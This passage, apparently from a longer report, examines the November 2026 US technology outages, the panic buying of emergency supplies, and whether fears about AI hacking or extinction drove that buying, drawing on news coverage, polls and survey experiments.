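In November 2026, Americans started to behave as if something terrible might happen. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft's email, the country's air traffic, a major bank and an intelligence agency. Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, calculated that it was probably the worst run of technology outages in 13 years, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*. The causes below come from that article, the timeline in CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), and Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*.

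| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams, worldwide | A dormant Windows defect, a surge in Teams traffic, and gateway capacity that was offline |
| 13 November | US flight departures, nationwide | A routine router replacement that overloaded the system |
| 16 November | Payments and accounts at JPMorgan Chase | A bug in a data centre, which the two outlets describe differently (hardware or software) |
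| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified internal network | A software patch |
| Mid-November | Apple's iCloud and other services | A faulty internal software update |

Officials denied that anyone had attacked these systems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of a connection between them. According to Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers on 18 November that the outages came from separate maintenance problems and technical changes.

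AI may still have played an indirect part. Since the spring, AI models have been finding security flaws in software faster than ever, and attackers can use the same tools, so companies release fixes after less testing than they once did. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that security teams can no longer introduce updates gradually. Steve Povolny of Exabeam, another security company, thought that if AI was involved, it was more likely that someone had used a tool to work faster, or that nobody had properly reviewed an automated change.

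Some press accounts went further, including Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, which relayed a report that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused most of the failures. The published causes don't fit that claim very well. The NSA's patch is a clear candidate for such a fix, but replacing a router is routine maintenance, and the Windows defect had been there all along. The official explanations are brief, though, and a company might not volunteer that it had rushed a repair.

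ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions* reported that 21 of the 26 more expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out by 15 November. Antena 3's *"Economia Apocalipsei". Teama de atacurile cibernetice a scumpit kiturile de supraviețuire*, published in Romania, cited CNBC's finding from card data that spending at brands specialising in emergency supplies was about 400% higher during the week of the outages than a year earlier. These brands are small businesses, so their sales can multiply without many people buying. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets said the extra purchases were not enough to make a noticeable difference to Walmart's sales.

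The buying began before the outages, though they probably intensified it. In the four weeks to 1 November, sales of tablets for disinfecting drinking water were 154% higher than a year earlier, and sales of disinfecting wipes were 72% higher, according to CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters*. Microsoft's email did not fail until 11 days later.

A rumour is a more likely cause. In late September the Pentagon issued a directive on military readiness, which people on social media misread as preparation for a 90-day blackout. One version gave 17 November as the start date, and manipulated videos appeared to show President Trump announcing it. Mint's *Doomsday fears, blackout rumours and tech outages* explained that the government had, by coincidence, scheduled a routine test of its emergency alert system for the same day. In her opinion piece, Al-Aqidi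 added a more general cause, that many Americans don't believe Washington's reassurances. The White House fired its cyber director that same week, which probably made the fear worse.

None of these reports includes a survey of shoppers' reasons for buying. Comments from shoppers and analysts to reporters point mainly to a fear of temporarily losing electricity, banking or deliveries. Sabrina Cepeda, a mother of three in Houston, bought propane and restocked food and medicine in case her family had to stay at home for several days. Steven Shemesh, an analyst at RBC, thought people wanted food in the house in case an outage lasted a couple of days.

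The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026) described fears about AI mainly as fears that hackers and other hostile actors would use it to wreak havoc, and noted little evidence that rogue AI had caused the outages. It also cited Quinnipiac's 73% alongside reports of empty shelves, which suggests that the two are linked, but nobody has shown that they are.

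A national poll taken in October supports the narrower reading. Of the Americans polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The purchases also make more sense as preparation for a cyberattack than for extinction, because a generator would help people through a blackout.

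The timing suggests the same thing. If fear of extinction had driven the shopping, sales should have jumped in the second week of September, when Coxon's post went viral. Survival Frog, an online shop for emergency supplies, measured its 450% surge from 27 October, seven weeks later. What some buyers read about AI in September may well have made them uneasy, and so more willing to believe a rumour, but the sales figures can be explained without that.

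The episode does show that Americans will spend money within weeks in response to a frightening prospect. But that prospect had a date, a simple remedy and visible signs that it was coming, and the warnings about extinction had none of these.

### What changes the fear

Experiments can show whether a message causes fear, because the researcher decides at random who sees it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested the common claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits.

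The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about those harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. So the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms looks wrong, at least for individual readers. It could still be true of newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, so they can't show whether the concern lasted or led anyone to act.

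In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and answered the title's question "Yes and No" in their subtitle. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. However, people choose their own films, and those who already disliked the idea of killer robots may have remembered them better. The study also predates ChatGPT, and someone can oppose a weapon without expecting it to end humanity. It modestly supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that films distort people's judgement of AI, but hardly tests his claim about their estimates of extinction.

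The Harvard study of Soares's audience didn't record what people did afterwards either. A better trial would assign people at random to read about extinction or about something else, then count how many signed a petition or donated part of their payment. It would need a large sample because few people do these things. If 2% normally signed, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. The total of 7,600 is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers could contact the same people a month later to ask how they had been sleeping and which issues would decide their vote.
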